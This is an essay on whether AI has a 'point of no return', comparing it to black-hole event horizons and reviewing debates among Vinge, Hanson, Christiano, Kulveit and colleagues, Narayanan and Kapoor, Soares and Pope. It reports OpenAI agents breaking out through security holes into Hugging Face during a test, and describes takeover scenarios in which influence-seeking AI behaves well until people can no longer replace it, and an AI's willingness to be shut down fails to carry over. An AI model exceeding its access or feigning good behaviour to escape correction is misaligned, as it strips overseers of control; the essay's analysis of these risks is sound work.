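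What a traveller feels when crossing the horizon depends on the size of the black hole. Gravity pulls harder on a falling traveller's feet than on the head. For someone two metres tall at the horizon of a black hole of ten solar masses, the difference is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, so nobody would live to reach it. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has about four million times the Sun's mass, and at its horizon the difference is only about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. A traveller would cross without noticing and have at most about a minute left. In the black hole of the galaxy M87, which is about 1,500 times heavier, the traveller could have more than a day. People watching from far away would never see the crossing, because the traveller would seem to slow down, redden and fade just outside the horizon.

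No instrument can detect an event horizon on the spot either, because physicists define it as the boundary of the region from which light will *never* escape. Where it lies now therefore depends on everything that will happen later.

A collapsing shell of matter shows how strange this is. The gravity of a hollow, perfectly round shell cancels out inside it, in Einstein's theory as in Newton's. Suppose an observer floats at the centre of a shell whose total energy is equivalent to the mass of a billion suns, and the shell is falling inwards at practically the speed of light. The shell will become a black hole when its radius shrinks to just under three billion kilometres. But the observer's last chance to leave comes when the shell is still twice that far away, about as far as Pluto is from the Sun. Light that leaves the centre at that moment will meet the shell just as the black hole forms,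 and get no further.

At that moment, the observer is in calm, empty space. Every instrument gives a normal reading, and the shell won't arrive for about five and a half hours. The observer will get almost no warning, because light from the shell travels barely faster than the shell does. If something broke the shell apart before it shrank to the critical size, no black hole would form, and the observer would have been free to leave all along. So no measurement made at noon could determine whether it was already too late to escape.

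Physicists who need a boundary they can locate in the present use the apparent horizon instead, which is roughly the outermost surface from which light aimed outwards gets no farther out at that moment. In the example, it appears only when the shell reaches the critical size, 2.7 hours after the observer's last chance. People who simulate black holes can find the apparent horizon while the simulation runs, but to find the event horizon they usually wait until the end and trace light rays backwards in time.

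### What carries over to AI

Some of this transfers to AI surprisingly well, but the part that gives the metaphor its force does not.

| Black hole | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon and the singularity are separate, and a traveller meets the horizon first | People could lose the ability to turn back long before superintelligence exists | Yes, though the order could also be the reverse |
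| A traveller crosses a large horizon without noticing | The last chance to keep control might fall on an ordinary working day | Possibly |
| Where the horizon lies depends on later events | Whether it is too late today depends on what people and machines would do tomorrow | Yes |
| Light gets in but not out | An AI trained on human writing may know people better than they know it | Only in part, since people can also study the AI from the inside |
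| No effort, however great, brings anything back | Taking back control would have a cost, which people might or might not be able to pay | No |
| The same fact blocks both sight and return | Prediction and control can fail separately | No |
| A black hole has no aims | An AI might act to keep people from turning back | No |

A horizon blocks sight and return for the same reason, but it doesn't do both to the same person. Someone outside can't see in but is free to leave, while someone who has fallen in can't leave but can still see out. People picture humanity outside the horizon when they say that the future is unknowable, but inside it when they say that there is no way back.

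Being unable to stop AI systems has no clear counterpart in a black hole. If a machine fell past the event horizon, a shutdown command sent from outside soon enough would still reach it, and only the machine's reply would be lost.

A point of no return with AI would also depend on later events, but those events include people's own decisions, whereas the observer inside the shell has no influence over what the shell does. If people believed the point had passed and gave up trying to keep control, their belief could help make it true. Even without this complication, it is hard to say whether anyone could date such a point.

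The more familiar horizon, the one seen from a beach, recedes as one sails towards it. The roboticist Hans Moravec seems to have had something similar in mind in 1982, when Vinge used the word "singularity" at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and intelligible for those taking part, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". The futurist Alexander Chislenko later proposed the name "Concept Horizon", because it implies an observer and a position that keeps moving.

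By 2008 Vinge partly agreed. He still favored the event horizon view more strongly than most people did, but granted that the point might be moot if people became smarter on the way there. Becoming smarter would take time, however, and in what he called a hard take-off, the whole change might take about a hundred hours, which he found frightening and most of his friends found unbelievable. It would also help only those who went along. Vinge was uneasy about part of society absorbing immense changes and moving away from the rest, for whom Moravec's curve would look much like a wall.

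### Fog, ants and the 1998 discussion

When Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea in 1998, the replies surprised Vinge. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. These commentators mostly accepted that this was possible, but disputed the claim that nobody could know what came afterwards.

Hanson's own comment went furthest, seeing "no sharp horizon" ahead, only a view that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". He rejected the assumption behind the goldfish comparison, that minds stand on a ladder and those on a lower rung can't grasp anything about those well above them. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people are capable of it. He distinguished sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express and eventually compute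 almost anything, and he counted humans as general, along with some very stupid computer programs. A general mind can understand a great deal about a cleverer one if somebody explains it in enough detail, and groups understand things that no single member does. The new minds might call for new concepts, but Hanson saw little reason to think that people couldn't learn or even invent them.

Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, made a similar point in terms of hardware. He argued that if people can work through any computation step by step, they differ from a superior mind as a computer with little memory differs from one with a lot, not as a wristwatch differs from a computer. An open-minded person could then understand anything such a mind did, "given time and data". The need for time is a serious limit, because oversight mostly means approving decisions by a deadline, without the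 ten years a historian might take to understand them. Researchers have since begun to test how much people can learn from programs that play games better than any human.

Others listed things that people could predict. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he expected economics to apply if several superintelligences competed. He granted that people might never be able to imagine being posthuman, but thought they could still predict much of what posthumans do. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction need not be certain and can simply give some futures a higher probability than others, as people could before the American presidential election of 1996. People can also rule out some futures, since even a very clever machine is unlikely to send a message faster than light. In the open debate that followed,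 Finney (1998) accepted that we may be like ants to the later minds, an even humbler comparison than the goldfish, but wrote that ants successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour.

Several commentators worried more about the effect of calling the world after the singularity "unknowable" than about whether the claim was true. Bostrom thought it created a mental block. Sandberg complained that it ends all further inquiry, as "It is the Will of God" does for some believers, and that it makes people feel helpless before something all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson reported that Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried to analyse that world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

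Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected that every singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. For example, a quantity x that grows at the rate x² reaches infinity at a finite date. If it grows at the rate x² − x³/1000 instead, the added term is negligible while x is small, but growth stops when x reaches 1,000. Benford's examples of resistance included glitches, power failures and the envy of everyone left behind. Vinge's singularity involved no infinity, so the two did not disagree on that point. A quantity that stops at 1,000 may also still have gone far past anything people can follow. Benford expected a small group to pass "beyond view", so his resistive term removes the infinity but leaves the horizon in place. He and Vinge did disagree about the balance of power. Benford thought that those who went ahead would still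 depend on everyone else for physical necessities, while Vinge expected them to have their own infrastructure before long.

Vinge partly conceded Hanson's main criticism. He had an intuition but no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he retreated to the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also described a superhuman that people might understand fairly well. Its self-aware part, which made the final decisions, might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because the system beneath it was correlating vast amounts of information outside its awareness. Vinge enjoyed speculating about the world after the transition, and thought such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

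In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list that hosted the open debate, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noticed that Vinge still liked the word. Nine days later, in words that Lorrey (1998) quoted in a reply, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, because calling the changes "less understandable" does describe them to some extent. But understanding comes in degrees, so once Vinge had retreated to that weaker claim, he was describing Hanson's fog.

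### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky had a more precise answer to total unpredictability, one that grants that the strong Event Horizon claim is true of chess moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, he asked what it then means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some ordinary grandmaster. A weak player shown a position would guess the same move for either of them, but can foresee that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won.

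The forecast can even be precise. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 91 per cent for a lead of 400 points and about 99 per cent for 800. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds it harder to foresee the stronger player's moves but easier to predict the result. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict that the car will end up at the airport.

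Vinge had come close to this himself. In his 1998 replies, he recalled his old suggestion that, after the singularity, any goal a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable. This suggestion predicts results without describing how they would be achieved. He agreed with Nielsen that some clear goals would remain out of reach.

The argument depends on knowing the stronger party's goal. Chess players want checkmate, and the friend wants to reach the airport. In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Anyone who knew that goal could predict that the machine would make a great many park benches, but not how it would make them. Without knowing the goal, people could predict only that the machine would probably achieve it, which is of little use for planning.

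So prediction is possible if people know the aims of the AI systems they build, and how well they can know those aims is a question about AI rather than about the nature of prediction. This is only partly reassuring, because if a far more capable AI had aims that conflicted with people's, the most predictable outcome would be that people lost. The general claim that people cannot see past the horizon would then be false, but it would be more likely that they could not turn back.

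### "Past the event horizon"

The metaphor has since passed from novelists and futurists to the people who build AI systems. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), a blog post by the head of OpenAI, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Of the three claims, Altman clearly asserted runaway growth, in a mild form. He wrote that AI was already helping people do AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and that robots might one day build more robots. But he expected the singularity to come "bit by bit". Exponential progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", yet it is one smooth curve. This is correct. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, wherever on the curve you start, and the past always looks flat by comparison. Because the curve looks the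 same from every point, it has no special point that could correspond to an event horizon.

Altman mostly rejected the idea that the future is unpredictable. He predicted systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and he wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", although he found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. His opening sentence seems to mean that people cannot turn back, but the rest of the post limits that claim. He wanted people to solve the problem of getting AI to act on what they really want, then to spread access widely, with society deciding on the bounds. These plans assume that people can still influence how AI develops. The best reading is that people could no longer return to a world where superintelligence wasn't on its way, which is compatible with their staying in control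 of it.

In July 2026 Altman kept the term "singularity" but dropped the idea of a horizon. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, quotes him as saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." The remark falls within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, but Vinge thought people could not see past the singularity, whereas Altman confidently expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive". He also said that he was thinking about what to do next for the first time in more than a decade. Again, he mainly described growth, recalling that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it.

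Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X. The post he was replying to discussed recent advances and mentioned the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His reply is too short to show whether he meant runaway growth, unpredictability or irreversibility, so readers can choose whichever seems most alarming.

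Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that for a singularity to occur, people would have to lose control of an AI, and the AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Jackson agreed that the agents had crossed a boundary. But they were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

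## The views that there is no single line

Two groups of writers deny that AI will cross a single line, but they draw different conclusions. Gradualists think people could lose control through many small changes rather than on a particular date. Sceptics think that talk of machines "surpassing" humans is confused, and that people can keep control of AI by ordinary means such as law, engineering and good management. Both views are about who stays in charge, unlike Hanson's fog metaphor, which was about how far ahead people can see.

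### Losing control by degrees

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thought an AI catastrophe would probably be slower than the popular image, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it does best on goals that somebody can measure quickly. For example, it is much easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded Bob to vote for Alice than whether it has helped him work out if he should. As AI improves, organisations will get better at reaching measurable goals much faster than at anything else. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might at first prevent crime, but later hide its failures and press people not to complain.

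For a while, people would spot such problems and choose better measures. Eventually, the system would be too complicated for anyone to fix without more AI, which would again pursue whatever people could measure. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many voters would sense that something was wrong and push for reform without knowing what to reform. Educated people would argue about whether anything was wrong, because for a time people really would be getting richer.

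In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that markets and governments treat people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions cannot run without people. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

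States also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who are willing to obey. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as cases where investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. They contrast these with "rentier states", which rely largely on revenue from oil or similar sources. Such states have less need to tax their citizens and tend to give them less attention.

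AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI might take over nearly all mental work, including the jobs people would otherwise have moved to. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would then resemble an oil state. Its automated police would obey an order to fire on a crowd, and its surveillance might let it break up protests before they began.

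Nobody has to plan any of this, because each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm lets AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses better. A ministry drafts its rules with AI because that is quicker, and an army automates because its rivals have. A student who expects AI to do most accountancy trains for something else, and with fewer accountants available, firms have more reason to buy the software. Anyone who refuses to use AI loses business or influence to those who use it. Suppose an organisation hands over 5 per cent of its remaining human decisions to AI each year. No year would look very different from the one before, but people would make 60 per cent of the decisions after ten years and only 13 per cent after forty.

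This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Each owner would still have an off switch but would lose too much by using it alone, and together the owners could no longer redirect the system as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy or the state does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is rich by economic measures.

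### The breaks that remain

Christiano did expect that a gradual decline might end suddenly. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, since such systems would behave well to gain more of it. These systems would be useful and look harmless while people could still replace them. They would lose their reason to behave well once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. In a less dramatic version, military leaders give an order one day and find that it has no effect.

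The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also describes a slow process that ends in a sudden break. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and faked evidence is so common that people no longer trust records or even messages from friends. Society might survive each of these harms separately, but together they weaken it until a modest shock is enough to cause a sudden collapse.

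Kasirzadeh's threshold depends on the strength of society, so a country could reach it in a year when AI had not improved at all. Tests of AI capabilities would give no warning. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a break of any kind, although they list the search for tipping points among their research priorities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats erosion as one of three routes to losing control, along with AI agents that someone releases and AI that speeds up its own development. More than one of these could happen, and a society that had already handed most of its decisions to AI would be poorly placed to deal with an intelligence explosion.

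### Whether people would notice and turn back

A slow decline ought to be easier to stop than a sudden one, because people have time to see it and change course. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes a related argument, "Checkpoints for Intervention", as one of three popular objections to the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

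Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the objection in sociological terms. Jedlička complains that in the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes matters worse and people put up little resistance as they slide towards disaster. History suggests that people would resist more. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison the data that companies use for training. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

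Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that noticing may not be enough, partly because the signs could mislead. In their simple model, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one that would alarm them into doing more.

Restraint would also put a country at an economic disadvantage. If two countries start with economies of equal size, and one limits AI and grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent, the cautious country's economy will be less than a quarter the size of its rival's after twenty years. Its citizens will have much less influence over the world, though they may have kept more control over their own government.

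Some remedies would only move the problem. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so they would lose influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as tracking the share of the economy that belongs to AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

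Jedlička is right that there is too little conflict in these accounts. They also say little about differences between countries, and the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent" is the weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently. But the history of resistance is less reassuring than it seems. The Luddites lost, as Jedlička more or less concedes. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, but they won because the studios still needed writers. On the gradual view, AI takes away that need. People would have time to resist, but they would grow weaker during it, so they would have to act while employers and governments still depended on them.

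Jedlička's own proposal, a "social singularity", brings back a sudden break. Society could change abruptly because people expect machines to pass some threshold, even if the machines never do. In much the same way, a bank can fail because people believe it is about to. The timing would depend on public opinion at least as much as on what AI could do.

### Why sceptics think the threshold is confused

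In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward the best-known alternative. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which nobody thinks of as a separate species. They argue that discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and organisations. An AI's power likewise depends on the money, machinery and permissions it can use, all of which people can limit. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, restrictions on access and automatic cut-offs, which engineers already use for other dangerous technologies.

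They also expect AI to spread slowly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products that companies build with it, such as an AI code editor. People then have to start using the products, and organisations have to adapt to them, which usually takes longest. Electric power brought American factories little gain for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around it. If AI follows the same pattern, most of its effects will take decades, laws and institutions will have time to adjust, and no single laboratory result could count as the turning point.

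Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that hardly any discussed such constraints as the chips, investment, politics or institutions on which AI development depends. Most assumed that capabilities would keep rising. This helps explain why a threshold can look so sharp in theory. However, they searched for papers in September 2024, four months before Kulveit and colleagues published an account of disempowerment that is almost entirely about institutions.

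A different objection is to the very idea of AI surpassing humans. Replying to Altman's remarks on the *Relentless* podcast, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and people learn constantly by acting in the world. An AI model has no body, and its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed while people use it. It can draft a contract better than almost anyone and still fail at something any child can do. Riemer and Peter therefore think the question of whether humans or AI models are more intelligent has no answer.

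Riemer and Peter also object to describing the agents in the Hugging Face break-in as "going rogue", because this blames the software and excuses OpenAI's engineers. The agents got out through security holes while trying to solve a test, which Riemer and Peter call a "gross failure of security governance". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly complains that "broken metaphors" about AI misdirect public concern and hinder good lawmaking.

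The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who has spent years proving that black holes are stable, is less opposed to the idea of a line. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) takes the event horizon to mean the arrival of AI that can keep improving itself without human help, and denies that anyone has built it. Some programs do improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding further changes, but people set its goals and designed the tests. Klainerman compares this partial progress to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but have never got them to work together as a living whole.

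Klainerman also doubts that AI can invent concepts that change a science, and asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" A learning program uses a gradient to find which small change will improve its score, and no series of small improvements to Newton's theory seems to lead to Einstein's. In mathematics, Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions. His idea transformed algebra, while Abel's proof is almost forgotten. Klainerman accepts that AI can do what Abel did but sees no sign yet that it can invent a concept as Galois did.

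### How defenders of a threshold can answer

The objection to a single ladder is correct, but machines can still surpass people without a common scale. Suppose that a strong human expert scores 5 at each of three skills. An AI that scores 9, 9 and 2 is neither above nor below the expert overall, but one that scores 9, 9 and 6 is better at all three skills, however they are weighted. Machines that surpass people in this way will do it skill by skill rather than on a single date. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a common scale either. An AI that surpassed people only at hacking, planning and persuasion might still be able to escape their control.

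The distinction between intelligence and power also has limits. People can decide what an AI may use only as long as the restrictions hold, and at Hugging Face they did not. Riemer and Peter are right about who was to blame, but bad engineering is one way people might lose control. Many people who fear AI have in mind a system that pursues a goal its makers gave it by means they never intended. They don't need to suppose that the system has become conscious. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, which supports the sceptics' case for ordinary safeguards, provided that companies put them in place.

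Klainerman's comparison with the origin of life overlooks that AI research can be automated gradually. A cell has to be nearly complete before it works at all, so chemists cannot start with a working one and replace its natural parts one by one. An AI laboratory is already a working loop that produces better AI, and companies are gradually replacing the people in it. The loop might one day run without people even if nobody ever builds a self-improving machine from scratch. Evolution had no gradient towards general relativity either, yet selection for survival and reproduction produced Einstein's brain, which found the theory.

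### What the results of 2026 have changed

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using as many as 10,000 agents. On 6 October it released hundreds of manuscripts from many fields of mathematics, and in November mathematicians and AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. These results disproved the views that AI could only recombine what people had already worked out and that it could not solve the great open problems. Klainerman held neither view and accepts that many of the proofs are correct, but he replies that settling a question somebody else has posed is different from creating a new field. The 2026 results don't show whether AI can create a new field. However, the problems had defeated people who knew all the existing methods, so it is getting harder to distinguish a clever proof from a new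 idea.

Riemer and Peter's claim that today's AI "cannot make itself smarter" now holds only in a narrow sense. A model's parameters stay fixed during use, and people still start each round of training. But AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it helps to make its successor smarter. Recursive self-improvement never required a single model to rewrite itself. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the idea a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people skip the technical details, and says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence. No one has published a method, but the technical details now include a good deal of research done by AI. This does not settle whether that research will keep speeding up or run into diminishing returns.

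Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly has held up better, because mathematics hardly tests it. A proof needs no customers, factories or safety licence, and a computer can check it, so little slows its spread. A hospital that wants to let AI prescribe drugs has to deal with doctors, patients, regulators and insurers. But AI research is more like mathematics than medicine in this respect, because a laboratory can put a new model to work on its own code the same day, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Slow diffusion is therefore a better reason to expect society to change gradually than to rule out a sudden jump in the capabilities of the laboratories' own AI.

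In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published five months after the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They are also unimpressed by people who came round to their view after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and ask how good those people's evidence was if one product could change their minds about where AI is heading. The same caution applies to a single spectacular proof, but less to a run of results over several months. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which may be true but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

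Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the usual claims about superintelligence each combine a view about direction with a view about speed. The year's results strongly support the view about direction, because AI is taking over difficult intellectual work, including some of the work of building AI. They provide much less evidence about how fast the rest of the world will change.

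### Slow change as a safeguard or a danger

Gradualists and sceptics can agree that AI will spread slowly and still expect opposite results. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow diffusion gives people time to find and fix problems, while Kulveit and colleagues think it is how people would lose their influence, through a series of individually reasonable decisions. They disagree about whether companies and governments that keep people in charge will do better or worse than those that don't.

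Narayanan and Kapoor think companies that control their AI well will often do better, because badly controlled AI makes a bad product. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise, which expanded aggressively and closed its robotaxi business after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The example fits dangers that customers and regulators can see, but it is less helpful for the decline that gradualists describe, in which the product works. If a bank's loans were cheaper, few customers would leave because AI had replaced its managers in making lending decisions. Ordinary safeguards could therefore prevent accidents but do little to preserve human influence.

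Mathematics may provide an early test, and much of the evidence comes from Klainerman, who is not a gradualist. AI can now write papers faster than mathematicians can check them. Doctoral students can have it do the work that used to teach them to think independently, and some young researchers wonder whether they have a future in the field. This closely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", where people stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over. Klainerman proposes ordinary remedies: more oral examinations, enforceable standards for giving credit, and a consortium to provide universities with AI tools that keep researchers' unpublished ideas private. He sees no reason to doubt that mathematicians can manage this. A gradualist would ask who will pay to train people to understand proofs once people are no longer needed to find or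 check them.

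## Arguing from apes, evolution and fables

Nobody has seen an AI escape all human control, so people who expect this to happen suddenly often argue by analogy with what humans did to other apes, how humans evolved, or old stories about magic that obeys too well. Such a comparison may show that a sudden break is possible, or just help people imagine one, but it isn't enough to show that one is likely.

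### Gorillas and people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the challenge of keeping control over more intelligent machines the "gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the line leading to humans, and that gorillas now have no say in whether their species survives. People don't hate gorillas, but they hunt some of them and clear forests where others live. People also sometimes look after them. The Virunga mountains had about 250 mountain gorillas in the early 1980s, and the population has grown a good deal since because people decided to protect it, a decision in which the gorillas had no part.

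The argument is that a fairly modest difference in ability was enough for humans to dominate gorillas. A human brain is about three times the size of a gorilla's and built on much the same plan. However, most human power comes from the tools, organisations and knowledge that earlier generations left behind, and an unarmed person alone in a forest is no match for a gorilla. This does little to weaken the comparison, because AI models learn from that same stock of knowledge.

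A more important difference is that gorillas did not design early humans, test them, choose what they would want or have a way to switch them off, so gorillas had no control to lose. People start with all these advantages over AI but may lose them, and the history of gorillas can't show whether they will.

That history also gives little support to the idea of a sudden break. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all that time gorillas lived much as they had before. Their numbers collapsed only recently, long after humans had become more capable than them. If the comparison supports any of the metaphors for losing control, it supports the event horizon, where the decisive moment passes unnoticed.

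### Evolution and the sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares uses human evolution to argue that there will be an abrupt and dangerous jump in what AI can do. He expects that some AI will eventually become able to apply its abilities far beyond its training, and will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He thinks the system's alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its makers intend, will prove shallow at the same moment.

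His "central analogy" is with natural selection, which favoured apes that passed on more of their genes. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and this worked well enough. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their aim, and they invented condoms. But their abilities carried over to new problems so well that people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

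Soares attributes the difference to the fact that accurate thinking helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training push a system towards it. No equally strong force pushes the system's goals towards its makers' goals, because a capable system could pursue almost anything. He imagines a company, OpenMind, whose AI answers moral questions well and lets certain characters remove it from video games. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the left turn, the AI's skills carry over to the wider world, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

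This differs from the chain reaction of the explosion view. People overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, and Soares thinks an AI could likewise make the turn without improving itself. He uses evolution as an example of abrupt change. On measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight, humans with machines far surpassed every other species in almost no time by evolutionary standards.

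Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that this leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of their learning too. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

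On this account, the leap came from a vast amount of learning that had been going to waste. Pope argues that AI companies have no such reserve, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Recovering what went into earlier models wouldn't help much. If each model took ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier models together would add only about 11 per cent to what the latest one used.

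Pope concludes from this that if we understand what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, we should stop mentioning evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. He imagines a carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Carmakers that don't do this can learn almost nothing from its record.

Pope also rejects the lesson about condoms. In Soares's story, humans resemble an AI trained in one setting and released into another. But each person alive today learned from scratch in the modern world, not on the ancient savannah, so Pope compares ancient and modern humans to two separate training runs on different data. If they behave differently, this doesn't show that a trained system changes its aims when its surroundings change.

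Pope still thinks that AI might improve very quickly, because it could speed up AI research or collect useful data for itself. He expects such feedback to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to manage, since researchers can experiment with weaker versions first. His argument therefore does not refute the explosion view, but it means that evidence for that view has to come from AI laboratories rather than from comparisons with apes.

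### The answers to Pope

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that his rule, applied consistently, would throw out most arguments from comparable cases. That may be so, but if we really know that a cause is missing, we should disregard the case. The rule's first condition is easier to challenge, because it isn't clear that we understand the human leap. Many animals could already pass on what they learned, through means such as teaching and imitation. If passing on more was so valuable, it is odd that no other species did it on a large scale. Culture might instead have taken off because of fire, language or some lucky discovery, and then evolved on its own. AI could conceivably make a lucky discovery too. But if nobody knows the cause, Soares can't show that AI shares it, and the analogy doesn't support either side much.

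*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate, criticises Pope for a different omission. Knowledge grows when people produce ideas, select the good ones and build on them, but Pope concentrates on how people produce and transmit ideas and neglects how they select and accumulate them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. According to the review, the AI models then available to the public could not do this to any significant degree, and models that could might go far beyond human knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 make this prospect less remote, but nobody can check a military strategy or a moral argument as reliably as a computer can check a proof.

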